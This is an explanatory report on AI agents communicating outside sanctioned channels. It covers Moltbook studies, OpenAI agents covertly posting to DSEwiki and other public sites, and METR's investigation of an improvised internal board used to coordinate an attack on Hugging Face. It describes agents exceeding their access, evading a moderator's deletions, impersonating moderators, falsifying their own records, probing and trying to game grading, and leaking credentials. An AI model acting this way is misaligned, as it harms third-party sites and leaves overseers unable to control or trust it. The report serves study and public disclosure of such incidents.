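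The benefit of vetting would depend on how many errors reviewers catch. In the earlier example, an agent that relied on 30 entries from a store with 2% false entries had about a 55% chance that all were true. If reviewers reject 80% of false entries and no true ones, that chance rises to about 88%. If the reviewers are copies that share the writers' blind spots and reject only 20% of false entries, it rises to about 62%. A human reviewer may have different blind spots, but could not keep up with hundreds of agents. When Cuadros and colleagues wrote, their system held only 12 event records, and the operator had approved ten of them.

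Overlapping reports could make automatic review more reliable. For its test with the lying scout, Anthropic calculated how well an agent would do if it ignored a scout once two others had contradicted it. A shared store could apply a similar rule if it recorded who wrote each entry and several agents reported on the same facts. But a stricter rule that accepted only facts confirmed by a second agent would fail in a hidden-profile task, because it would reject the facts the group needed to find the right answer.

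## Public records of agents posting to one another

In the experiments described so far, researchers set the tasks and usually built the store. Two public websites hold large numbers of posts that agents wrote outside these experiments. Moltbook is a forum for AI agents, whose owners sign them up. People wrote or prompted many of its posts, so it is hard to tell what the agents did by themselves. DSEwiki is a German-language wiki for programmers, where agents that were supposed only to read the internet began leaving messages in May 2026. These agents had a practical reason to write to one another, but outsiders can see only their posts, not the reasoning behind them.

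### How agents join and post on Moltbook

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. He said he had written none of its code and had directed an AI assistant to write it. The site works much like Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in topic groups called submolts, while people are only supposed to read.

An agent's owner must first set it up, usually with OpenClaw, an open-source program for running AI assistants. The agent registers with an API key, a secret code that software uses to identify itself, and the owner claims the agent by posting a message on X. According to Schlicht, the agent then checks the site about every 30 minutes. It reads, posts and votes by sending typed commands instead of clicking on a web page.

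Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March for an undisclosed sum and moved the Moltbook team into its Superintelligence Labs. By 6 June Moltbook claimed almost 2.9 million registered agents, but only about 207,000, or 7%, had a verified human owner.

A cryptocurrency token called MOLT launched alongside Moltbook, and its price rose by more than 1,800% within 24 hours. The rise sped up after the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen followed Moltbook's account on X. The price rise is a sign of how excited people were about Moltbook, but it is not evidence that the agents had an economy of their own.

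### How much of Moltbook people wrote

At first, Moltbook had no way to check that a poster was an agent. Reece Rogers, a journalist at Wired, got in by copying the commands that agents use, then posted himself. In February the site began requiring posters to solve a maths puzzle about lobsters, written in garbled text that a language model can read quickly enough to answer in time but a person usually can't. However, a person can have a model solve the puzzle, and the puzzle doesn't stop owners from telling their agents what to post.

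Several journalists concluded that owners were closely involved in what their agents posted. Kai Nicol-Schwarz of CNBC reported that a human seemed to have explicitly directed each post or comment. Mike Peterson of The Mac Observer found that people had directly produced most of the viral screenshots, and The Verge linked several prominent accounts to people with something to promote.

Weak security made authorship even less certain. On 31 January, 404 Media reported that an unprotected database let anyone take control of any agent on the site. Researchers at the security company Wiz then found a key in the site's public code that let them read and change the site's data. Until Moltbook fixed these faults, an outsider could have posted in any agent's name. The data also showed that the 1.5 million agents registered at the time belonged to only 17,000 people, an average of about 88 each, so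 the number of accounts is a poor measure of the number of independent participants.

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Ning Li (2026) tried to distinguish human influence from the agents' own behaviour using the timing of their posts. An agent left alone posts at fairly regular intervals because its software runs it on a schedule, and extra prompts from a person make those intervals less regular. None of the viral episodes that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous account. After the site had been offline for almost two days, accounts with irregular timing returned first, as one would expect if people were tending them. Timing is indirect evidence, however, because a faulty connection can make an autonomous agent's posts irregular, and an agent that posts regularly may still be playing a character its owner wrote.

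### What the studies of Moltbook measured

In *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), David Holtz studied the forum's first three and a half days, when about 6,000 agents were active. As in human social networks, activity was very uneven, and short chains of contacts connected most of the agents. But more than 93% of comments received no reply, and only about a fifth of the links between agents ran in both directions. About a third of all messages were exact copies of other messages.

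In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo and Garcia (2026) used a much larger set of posts and emphasized the similarities more. A few posts attracted most of the attention, and interest in a post faded with time, as it does among people. Unlike in human discussions, upvotes rose more slowly than comments as a discussion grew.

Jiang and colleagues (2026) sorted about 44,000 early posts by topic for *Humans Welcome to Observe* and found that agents soon moved on from greetings and introductions to promotion, rewards and politics. Posts about consciousness and religion drew the most press coverage. The Economist suggested that agents produce these posts because models were trained on a great deal of social media and reproduce what people write there.

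In *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, Ming Li and colleagues (2026) found that agents changed little through contact with one another. The agents barely adjusted what they wrote in response to votes or to the agents they had talked with, and none stayed influential for long. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a shared social memory. The site keeps its posts, but an agent that visits every half hour sees only a small and changing part of the forum.

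The studies disagree largely because they count different things as social interaction. Holtz, and De Marzo and Garcia, looked at the shape of the network, and a network can resemble a human one simply because popular posts are easier to find. Li and colleagues looked for lasting influence, which is closer to what Lowe and colleagues called positive listening. There is some evidence of listening within a single exchange. In a study of risky instructions on Moltbook, Manik and Wang (2026) found that posts telling others how to do something were more likely than other posts to draw replies urging caution. Agents seem to respond to individual posts but carry little of them into what they write later.

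Counting replies could also miss a lot of influence, because an agent can read a useful tip and act on it without leaving any trace on the forum. All of these studies cover the early weeks, when people interfered most, so they may not describe the forum as it is now.

### Calls for private channels

Some of the most widely shared posts called for places where people could not listen. TechCrunch reported on one in which an agent encouraged others to create an end-to-end encrypted language, which only the sender and receiver could read. Readers took such posts as a sign that agents wanted to escape oversight.

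Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, investigated the three most viral screenshots of agents discussing private communication. He traced two to accounts linked to people who were marketing messaging apps for agents, and found that the post shown in the third did not exist. Some agent may still have asked for private communication without being told to, but these screenshots are poor evidence of it.

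Moltbook already let agents send each other private messages, but the key that Wiz found also gave access to those messages, along with 35,000 email addresses. Moltbook fixed the flaw within hours of hearing about it.

### Six weeks on DSEwiki

The agents on DSEwiki found a channel that their developer had not given them. Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen described it on 4 September 2026 in collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Von Arx leads Nightingale, an AI safety nonprofit. The four had searched the public internet for other traces of agents after OpenAI's agents attacked the software-sharing platform Hugging Face in July.

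The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recounts in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* how they narrowed the search. They asked Kimi K3, a language model from another company, what kinds of website an agent with read-only access might still be able to write to. The model suggested forums, bulletin boards and early wikis. When they asked for examples, the second wiki program it listed was the one DSEwiki appears to run on.

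DSEwiki was easy to overlook because it was 25 years old and people had edited it only 20 times in the past decade. An old feature of its software let the agents write to it with the access they had been given for reading.

The agents first tried to edit a public wiki on 11 May, on a site other than DSEwiki. They made their first successful edit on DSEwiki on 24 May and started by posting lists of links useful for their tasks. On 2 June a human moderator noticed the posts and cleaned them up as spam. The agents kept editing, and activity jumped on 16 June. Agents began to address one another directly, and over the next week they made about 13,000 edits, or more than one a minute.

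On 19 June an agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. It posted a warning and made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ", so that the moderator would reach it last. The posting stopped abruptly on 22 June, after agents had edited pages on 26 of the previous 30 days. They posted again only on 1 and 2 July, in what Willison calls a last flurry on a different topic.

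The investigators reported about 18,000 posts, most of them on DSEwiki and the rest on related sites. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 3,700 distinct names, or about five posts per name. The published data is smaller, with 14,666 edits to 4,584 pages under 3,103 names, according to TechSpot. Some posts are lost because the wiki kept a permanent copy only of edits longer than 64 characters.

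### What the agents wrote and why it could help

The posts suggest that the agents were answering timed questions by looking things up on the web. The questions they copied onto the wiki were about topics such as the wages and education of American workers, although Ars Technica described the setting as probably a test of hacking ability. Tasks usually had five questions. In one example, the agent believed it had 15 minutes and 44 seconds for the first question, then a break of 43 and a half minutes before the next. It did not know what the next question would be, but it could use the break to think, search and run experiments.

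Under this arrangement, an agent can post during its break and lose almost no working time. The post can save another agent much of its limited time if both have the same or a similar question. Many agents evidently did, because they asked for answers, pooled their results and gave pages names such as "DataUSACashiersMastersSequenceLive5", which refers to Data USA, a public website of American statistics.

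Agents at first posted links and later posted answers. A reader who gets a link still has to look up the number, but can check that the source is right. A bare answer saves more time but is harder to trust, because checking it means doing most of the task again.

In other posts, agents pooled information that no single agent could have had. They set up regular signals to find out when their runs would end, since an agent cannot report its own end but others can see when its signals stop. The agents also tried to predict which questions they would get later.

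In some posts, agents shared ways around the limits of their environment. One agent posted such a trick on 20 June, and 14 minutes later another claimed to have used it successfully. If the claim is true, this is a clear case of positive listening.

The backup page is also better evidence of an intention to communicate than anything in the Tampere experiment, where an agent that saved a number might have been keeping it for itself. An agent that warns of deletions and names another page to try if the current one disappears is clearly writing for a reader.

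### Comparing the wiki with Moltbook

In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Tomer Simon (2026) objects to calling DSEwiki a message board. Simon works on security at Microsoft and used to study how people communicate in disasters. He notes that when phone networks fail, people gather on whatever channel still works and improvise groups, roles and rules there. He argues that the agents did the same on DSEwiki, and again on a separate board inside OpenAI that came to light in July. In his view, they built a social network where they chose their own names, replied to one another, developed norms and acted for the group.

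The comparison fits some of the record. Thousands of names appeared on a site that nobody had reason to visit, and agents continued their exchange after a moderator deleted it. But the evidence that agents had leaders and that individuals made sacrifices comes mainly from the board inside OpenAI. Simon himself warns that the two incidents are not independent, because the agents in both came from one developer.

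Moltbook looks more like a social network than DSEwiki does, with profiles, votes and topic groups. But its agents had no common task, and a post about consciousness gives other agents nothing to act on. On the wiki, an agent short of time could use another's answer immediately. That difference could explain why agents on Moltbook seemed to influence each other so little while agents on DSEwiki passed on techniques within minutes. The Moltbook agents also ran for thousands of owners with different instructions, whereas the wiki agents appear to have come from one company and to have had similar tasks.

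Simon also distinguishes between how well a group coordinates, whether its beliefs are true, and whether it stays within its authority. The agents on DSEwiki coordinated well enough to keep pages alive, and they exceeded their authority. It is unknown how often their answers were right.

### Whose agents they were

The investigators had several reasons to think that the wiki agents were OpenAI's. The Insider's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI использовали чужой сайт для обмена способами обхода ограничений*, a Russian summary of Reuters' first story, reports that about half of the names referred to the company. Examples include "OpenAIResearcher" and "OAIResearchMar26". ICT Business' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub* reports that about 98.5% of the nearly 17,000 edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI often uses. The speed of the editing and the test-like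 questions also pointed to an AI developer.

None of this evidence is conclusive by itself. Anyone can type a name into a wiki, and these agents also impersonated the site's moderators. Many companies rent computers from Azure, and some of the traffic came through anonymising services and other cloud companies, which made it harder to trace.

The investigators concluded from the pattern of visits that OpenAI had found the board and probably intervened. Internet addresses linked to the company first visited the wiki on 21 June, and the agents stopped a day later. On 26 June, 33 such addresses visited, accounting for 30% of all the activity that collusion.wiki attributes to individuals at OpenAI.

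OpenAI then acknowledged its agents' involvement. In a post on X, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times* (2026), it referred to "the 'wiki incident,' where our agents wrote to several internet sites". The statement does not confirm who wrote any particular post or exactly how many sites were involved.

The investigators also believe these were not the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI gave the same reason for leaving the wiki out of its report on that attack. The two groups may still be related. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the wiki explains the origin of the "zz" prefix in the later incident. The prefix could have passed from one group to the other, for instance through training. But copies of similar models could also have come up with it independently, since a name beginning with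 "zz" sorts last alphabetically.

### Further sites

The public wiki data let other people search for the same material elsewhere, and within days they had found more sites, though their counts differed. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's rogue AI agents accessed more websites to communicate than originally believed* gives counts of 18 from Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, 23 from Von Arx's group and at least 10 from the software developer Kenneth Russell DeGraff. Reuters' *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* reports that all the investigators Reuters spoke to put the number above 10, though Reuters could not verify every claim.

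The investigators looked for strings of text that also appeared on DSEwiki, for similar usernames, and for the same obscure questions. For example, DeGraff found links to two American budget documents on a wiki about video games and, on a Polish text-sharing site, six ways to download the same documents. The file numbers on the two sites matched. Inc. Russia reports that the Polish site also held almost 120 messages about cancer statistics from the state of Iowa, in which agents handed work to one another and spelled out who should do what next.

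Most of the Iowa messages date from 16 June, the day activity on DSEwiki jumped. A common cause seems likely, such as the start of a new batch of tasks, but only OpenAI could confirm it.

Some of the sites were purely incidental channels. Vanderbilt University and the University of Toronto each run a service that shortens web addresses and publishes statistics on their use, and agents stored data in those statistics. Fortune (2026) reports that agents requested one Vanderbilt address tens of thousands of times, which wrote their queries to an FBI crime database into a public log. The log also exposed a user's access key for the database. DeGraff did not test the keys he found, and reported them to the FBI and the university. The agents could have leaked this sensitive information without meaning to, simply by writing it where the public could read it.

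Other sites held much less. Fortune reports that agents made nearly 30 edits, from May to July, to a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts high school teacher set up in 2008. The agents used it to share links useful for their work.

On 23 September, the research group Transluce reported earlier agent activity on urlquery.net, a public service that scans web addresses for threats. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) found that agents had used the service to get around limits on their internet access since at least 6 March, and possibly since November 2025. They connect at least some of this activity to the groups of agents already attributed to OpenAI. They also found three attempts to hack providers of public data, one of them an Australian government website.

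The earliest sign of agents using the service to widen their access dates from March. It is not evidence that agents were leaving each other messages by then, and the first known attempt to write on a wiki is still the one on 11 May.

All these searches look for strings from DSEwiki, so they are biased toward finding agents that worked on the same tasks as the DSEwiki agents. Agents with other tasks, or from other companies, could have used other sites without leaving any matching text.

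### OpenAI's reply and the dispute over disclosure

OpenAI had not told the public about the wiki before the investigators did. Reuters reported on 4 September, citing two people familiar with the matter, that company officials had learned of it weeks earlier. Four people said that legal advisers and others had resisted attempts to widen an internal investigation. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. It also said it could not respond to the findings in detail because neither Reuters nor the investigators had shared them in advance.

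A day later, OpenAI conceded that it had not disclosed the episode and promised a framework in the coming weeks for reporting such events, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The company said it had viewed the wiki as a case of misalignment, the industry's term for unintended behaviour by AI, similar to cases in its earlier safety reports. By contrast, it said it had treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident because it affected the security of OpenAI and third parties, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions*.

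How convincing this is depends partly on what the agents did to the wiki. Reuters judged that the agents' use of the other sites fell short of hacking and was in some ways closer to spam. But the DSEwiki agents had also tried to interfere with how the site itself worked. The Insider reports that Lukasz Olejnik, a security researcher at King's College London, considered this attempted hacking. OpenAI disputed his view. Either way, the agents made work for a third party, a volunteer who had to clear thousands of posts off the site.

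Mowshowitz argues that the wiki matters mainly because the agents had an entirely harmless task, and that the harm to the wiki is not the main reason to disclose. He accepts that OpenAI's agents also showed every ability revealed in the posts in later events. But an observer who knew only about Hugging Face might think that agents organise like this only when a company tests them on hacking, and the wiki shows that they can also do it when asked to look up statistics. He believes that OpenAI knew this before the July attack and kept it from the outside investigators. He wants the law to require disclosure rather than leave the decision to companies.

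The dates support part of his case. If the visits in June came from OpenAI staff, somebody at the company had seen the board more than two weeks before the attack began on 9 July. The visits do not show whether they told anyone else, or whether the people running the later tests knew. Willison doubts that a cover-up would have made sense, because the evidence was on dozens of public websites. But outsiders found it only in late August, by looking for this kind of behaviour.

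On 9 September, when Reuters asked about the further sites, OpenAI did not say how many its agents had used or why it had kept quiet for months. It said it was reviewing agent activity more broadly and had so far found nothing that matched the Hugging Face incident in severity or scale. The company has accepted that its old practice was inadequate, writing that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand for this new phase of model capabilities" (quoted in Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). The remaining disagreement is over who decides which events to report, and Mowshowitz would not be satisfied with a framework that OpenAI writes and applies itself.

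### How many agents, and how they found the wiki

Readers cannot tell from the DSEwiki posts how many agents took part. The figure of 3,700 is a count of names, and an agent could use several names or share one with others. There would be about 1,850 writers if each agent used two names on average, or about 7,400 if two agents shared each name. Neither figure includes agents that only read. Internet addresses are not much help, because many agents can work from the same one.

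It is also unclear how so many agents came to the same obscure site. Willison suggests that the agents may have been in training. Reinforcement learning, a common training method, strengthens whatever behaviour leads to high scores. If agents that used the wiki scored better, later versions of the model might have tended to go there from the start. The investigators could not establish whether the tasks were part of training or testing.

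Another possibility is that the wiki was a focal point in Schelling's sense. Models trained on much the same text may choose the same places, and Kimi K3, a model from a different company, quickly named the same type of wiki software. This would explain the choice of software better than the choice of DSEwiki among all the sites that run it. A few early agents could have found DSEwiki by searching, and others could have come across their posts while looking for the same statistics.

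The agents' reasons for writing are mostly hidden too. A post that asks for an answer has an obvious purpose, but an agent that posts an answer might want to help others, might expect answers in return, or might be continuing the page in its existing style. The investigators note that the agents' recorded reasoning, which only OpenAI holds, would probably reveal much more about their motives and strategy.

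The posts also don't show whether the sharing raised anyone's score. A reader could check the posted answers against the original statistics, but a correct answer may have been posted too late for anyone to use. Reading the wiki also used some of an agent's limited time, and a wrong answer could have misled every agent that copied it. OpenAI could compare the scores of agents that read the wiki with the scores of agents that had the same questions but didn't read it, but it would have to account for the possibility that more capable agents were more likely to find the wiki.

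## How agents organised on an unsanctioned message board at OpenAI

OpenAI's agents built a message board in July 2026, and about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used it. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mostly to get around a check on their work that OpenAI was not actually running. Outsiders who studied DSEwiki had only the agents' posts, but three outside researchers could also read the recorded reasoning of the agents on OpenAI's board, so they could follow how roles and rules developed.

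### How the investigators worked

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent six days at OpenAI with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, over three visits between late July and mid-August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own report. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, a benefit it values at about $400,000.

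The investigators had two main sources. One was a copy of 1.2 million entries from the part of the package cache that served as the board. Most entries were fragments of files, and together the entries made up more than 70,000 messages and files. The other source was about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, often over millions of tokens.

OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the break-in. These covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI added about 1,200 transcripts that a simple text search had linked to the board, some of which were already in the first set. The investigators then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their writers. They found the exact action that produced 93 of them, and a likely writer for nearly all the rest.

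No team could read this much text in six days, so GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and the investigators checked samples. It made mistakes that they did not catch for some time. It missed a large amount of data for one early chart, and it once reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, so METR warns that its summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models involved in the incident. The investigators did not notice it lying, but they aren't confident they would have.

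The agents had learned to falsify parts of their own records, and at least 96 transcripts appear to contain small tests of this. METR found no sign of larger falsification but cannot rule it out.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text. It withheld the sizes of the agents' budgets, for example, and allowed only 30 quotations of raw reasoning. METR says it marked every omission that mattered to its conclusions. It also says it worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this worry influenced some decisions about drafting and redaction, but it stands by its findings.

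OpenAI also chose the period, which METR gives as 26 June to 13 July. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives it as 7 to 13 July, the dates of nearly all the transcripts. The main source for what happened before and after the period is OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), whose claims METR did not check.

### Earlier boards and what survived them

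The cache was part of a program called Artifactory. OpenAI ran its own copy so that agents could install software without direct access to the internet. Many agents shared this copy and, until July, a single login.

On 12 May, an agent in training needed a file it could not access. It reasoned that another agent might have the file and left a note that read "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. OpenAI later found other cases in training where an agent had written to shared infrastructure only to leave itself a reminder or to test the system. Agents that found these messages sometimes concluded that other agents were present and began to write back. In the Tampere experiment, by contrast, agents used each other's entries but rarely mentioned other agents.

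An internal OpenAI team observed activity on the board in late May, and on 27 June responders traced a security alert to agents using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Heavy use by agents then brought Artifactory down on 4 July, and OpenAI replaced it with a fresh copy on 6 July, which erased the messages. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the board or understand its significance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

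About 95% of the agents in the July incident ran on an unreleased research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. The new copy of Artifactory did not erase habits the research model had learned in training. OpenAI had trained the model to be persistent and to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. Some of this training took place while earlier boards existed, and it rewarded some agents for using improvised channels. How quickly the agents organised in July is therefore poor evidence of what a model without such training would do.

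### From one request for help to 1,200 agents

On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its tests with ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks, and began launching tens of thousands of agents. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known weakness and must use it to obtain a secret string, called a flag. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the tasks are unintentionally impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks (22%) that no model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. An agent with a solvable task could submit its answer and stop, while one with an impossible task kept looking for other ways to pass. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

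Agents that turned to Artifactory for help could see which packages others were fetching. By the afternoon of 8 July, some had started a small board in one part of the system. An agent that later named itself PHASEONE10841, after its task, didn't know about that board. It found that it could create folders in the cache, and spent about seven hours working on its task and testing what the folders could do. At about 23:00 UTC, it put a request for help in a folder name, and this became the first message on the main board. OpenAI dates the first write to 16:01, which may have been one of the tests.

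Other agents also posted messages as folder names, using capitals and abbreviations. They began each name with "zz". METR believes they did this to make their messages appear first, because their tool listed the cache in reverse alphabetical order. PHASEONE10841 may have got the idea from an item called "zzhacked" that it had seen in the cache, rather than from DSEwiki.

Within three hours of the first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Newcomers often understood messages that seemed too terse to make sense alone. METR suggests this may be because the agents were copies of the same model with similar tasks. The founder concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same moment, but most had probably copied the founder.

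OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July, and by the end of 13 July about 1,200 had used the board. They were a small minority of the agents in the tests, at most 6% if OpenAI launched 20,000 or more.

Agents began looking for a way into Hugging Face on 9 July, and from 11 to 13 July they broke into the company's internal systems and copied private data. Of 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. At about 01:30 on 12 July a large share of the agents suddenly stopped, and METR does not know why. The 11 agents that GPT-5.6 Sol had identified as the main coordinators of the attack were all gone by early that day. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, a day after linking its agents to the attack.

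### Messages and files

METR sorted the entries with text patterns, such as the word at the start of a message. These are its counts for 7 to 13 July:

| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Information, ideas and replies | 37,386 |
| Questions and requests | 19,261 |
| Results | 6,716 |
| Coordination, such as claiming a task or asking others to wait | 3,810 |
| Automatic logs | 3,115 |
| Files | 5,161 |

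The patterns are rough and METR's totals differ slightly between tables, but the agents clearly used the board mainly to share and request information. Only about 5% of the messages in the table were explicitly about coordination.

A folder name can hold only a limited amount of text, so agents cut files into pieces, encoded them and posted each piece as a separate entry. Over the board's life, more than a million entries made up 5,855 identified files, an average of about 180 pieces per file. The investigators could reassemble 4,489 of these files. The rest were damaged or incomplete when the investigators found them, so agents may have lost a good deal of work in transfer.

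Many agents wrote programs to send and collect the pieces, but they still had trouble with the volume. By the evening of 9 July, the list of top-level entries alone was 14 megabytes, far more than an agent could read in full.

The board also served as a memory for individual agents. Their virtual machines sometimes restarted without warning, which returned an agent to an earlier state and erased what it had done since, but the messages it had posted stayed on the board. Agents began to save backups of their notes there, and one found messages it didn't remember writing.

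### A successor and a coordinator

About ten hours after the first message, an agent with the same task as the founder reached the board. It named itself PHASEONE[big], where the bracketed word replaces a part that OpenAI removed. It had a much larger remaining budget than the founder and asked for the founder's notes. The founder decided that the newcomer could take over the research and posted an encoded file with its findings and the state of each project. The newcomer learned from the file, for example, that agents had already inspected one piece of source code, so it did not repeat the inspection.

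This was the kind of relay in which good notes let one run continue another's work. But both agents were running at the same time, so the successor could ask questions, which a later run with only notes could not do.

PHASEONE[big] took on a coordinating role without being appointed, after it noticed a lot of duplicate work and decided to delegate instead of doing everything itself. It sent hundreds of assignments to named agents, many of which passed parts of the work on. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with PHASEONE[big]. It sent about 10% of all assignments on the board during its active periods. Its share fell from close to 20% on 9 July to about 5% by 11 July, when other agents were directing the attack on Hugging Face. These are rough estimates, but the board evidently had one prominent coordinator among many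 and kept working as that agent's influence declined.

PHASEONE[big] also appointed recruiters, long-running agents that looked for others with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that endangered their own tasks. METR calls these self-risking experiments.

In one series of experiments, agents tried to find out how their work was graded. They normally couldn't see this because an agent's run ended when it submitted its answer. On 9 July, an agent called 49903 proposed leaving behind a program that would report to the board once grading began. Several agents tried this. Some triggered their own programs by mistake and apologised to the board, but a few reports did come from the grading process. These showed little more than that grading had started, and the agents lost interest.

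PHASEONE[big] later read the old reports, decided the project mattered and gave it new owners. Without a record, the project would probably have ended with its first participants. The new owners' recruits failed throughout 10 July. On 11 July, one recruit sent back the beginning of the command that started the grading program, after receiving technical help from at least half a dozen agents.

### An invention made twice

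The mailbox shows how a convention spread. The main list had grown too long, so on the evening of 9 July an agent created a folder for messages addressed to it and announced the folder on the board. No agent ever posted in the folder.

About five hours later, a second agent had the same problem and the same idea, apparently without knowing of the first attempt. It created an inbox and asked others to reply there. When it wanted to answer another agent with the same task, it could not find an inbox for that agent because the practice was only minutes old. The other agent sent a message to the new inbox about five hours later and eventually made its own.

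About eight hours after the second agent's attempt, another inbox appeared. Within minutes, an agent inspected it, reasoned that this was a new convention with a shorter list to read, and copied it, creating an inbox that eventually held 124 entries. This is the earliest clear case of copying that METR found, and the practice then spread widely.

The first mailbox was as good a solution as the second, but a mailbox is useful only if others write to it. The second agent had a partner with the same task and a reason to reply, so its mailbox could then serve as a precedent in Lewis's sense.

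### Holds, vetoes and signatures

Agents that shared files and tools needed a way to avoid interfering with one another, so they began naming owners for shared items, posting HOLD when others should leave something alone, and posting VETO when they objected to a plan.

Sometimes this worked well. One team had agreed that only one agent, which METR calls B, would write to a certain shared file. The file disappeared and B did not answer. A teammate, D, had a copy but hesitated to break the rule. It recalled that another agent had once waited before acting in an emergency, and decided to do the same. D announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When B returned, it thanked D and resumed responsibility for the file.

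In other cases the rules failed. One agent announced a more consequential step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Nobody replied in time, so it went ahead. Another agent found that somebody had changed a shared item despite its HOLD, so a planned job would run the wrong instructions. A third noted that many agents were ignoring a hold that it was still obeying. The board could not enforce any of these rules, unlike Vercel Board with its leases.

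Anyone could post on the message board under any name. On the morning of 13 July, an agent reported that it had accidentally posted as another agent and triggered an action. Another agent responded by digitally signing its messages. To do this, an agent creates a pair of linked keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. It signs a message with the secret key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature.

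Signing shows that two messages came from the same key holder, but not who that holder is. An agent could still have claimed another's name when first publishing a key. Signing was still an improvement, because a name alone proved nothing on the board. Nineteen agents published keys within about two and a quarter hours, and by the end of the day they had sent 429 signed messages. At least one reader wondered whether to verify a signature, but apparently acted on the message without doing so. Signing began only after most of the agents and the main coordinators of the attack had gone. METR saw a later group of agents rediscover the board and start signing messages, but this was after the period it was allowed to study.

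### Whether one agent could have done as much

METR believes the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Besides the reports on grading, these included solvable versions of many impossible tasks and shared tools for reaching the internet. Agents completed much of this work, but METR's comparison with a single agent is a judgement made without a control group. METR acknowledges that only further experiments could show how hard the milestones were to reach.

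The reports on grading are the best evidence for METR's view. An agent that stops when it submits cannot read a report on what happened afterwards, however large its budget, though in a series of runs with a private notebook, the first run could leave a report for the second. An agent also cannot learn from an experiment that ends its own run. In one case, an agent tried to make its machine restart and then stopped posting. Within about ten minutes, others had posted warnings not to repeat the attempt. A later run could have learned the same lesson from a persistent note, but hundreds of agents could try such experiments at the same time and on different tasks.

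The break-in at Hugging Face looks more like agents pooling their separate finds, as each could start from what the others had posted. On 9 July, the founder asked whether anyone had login details for the site. On 10 July, an agent called 38148c found some and posted them. Early the next day, the same agent found a first way in, another agent reproduced it, and by the afternoon an agent called JAN183411 had gained deeper access.

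However, 38148c made two of the most important discoveries itself. OpenAI attributes the main confirmed chain of the break-in to a single instance of the research model, although it also describes steps taken by several agents. One capable agent might have done much of this with more time.

METR could not compare the group with isolated agents that had private notes and the same total budget, because OpenAI had already deactivated the research model. The many agents in the July tests that never found the board are not a fair substitute, because they were more likely to have solvable tasks and less time to reason.

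By 13 July the agents had also failed at their main aim, which was to find a general way past the grading they expected. METR says it is difficult to tell how much of the coordination helped them and how much distracted them.

### A check that OpenAI never ran

Within an hour of the first message, an agent suggested that agents could calculate the flag for any task without solving it. Another agent later obtained the real flag for its own task and confirmed that the calculated one matched. From then on, even agents with impossible tasks could produce a correct answer.

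The agents believed that submitting the calculated flag would be useless. They had read the ExploitGym paper and concluded that a language model would read each transcript and reject any flag obtained in an unintended way. They had also read in their task instructions that other approaches would fail. METR believes that OpenAI never implemented this check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flag.

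The mistake affected almost everything the group did. Agents that had seen their calculated flag called themselves "poisoned", because they expected the grader to find it in their transcripts, and warned newcomers not to look at theirs. When the founder handed over its notes, it told its successor that the grading was strict, and the successor set hundreds of agents to work on getting around it. METR believes these efforts made up most of the board's activity from the evening of 9 July until the attack on Hugging Face, which was mainly an attempt to learn how the grading worked.

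The agents therefore did not need those days of work to pass. If they had known this, OpenAI would instead have had to deal with passing scores on tasks that nobody can solve.

Copies of one model that read the same paper might all have drawn the same mistaken conclusion without the board. But new agents found the conclusion presented there as established fact. Agents also used the board to organise a large division of labour around the conclusion, which no isolated agent could have done.

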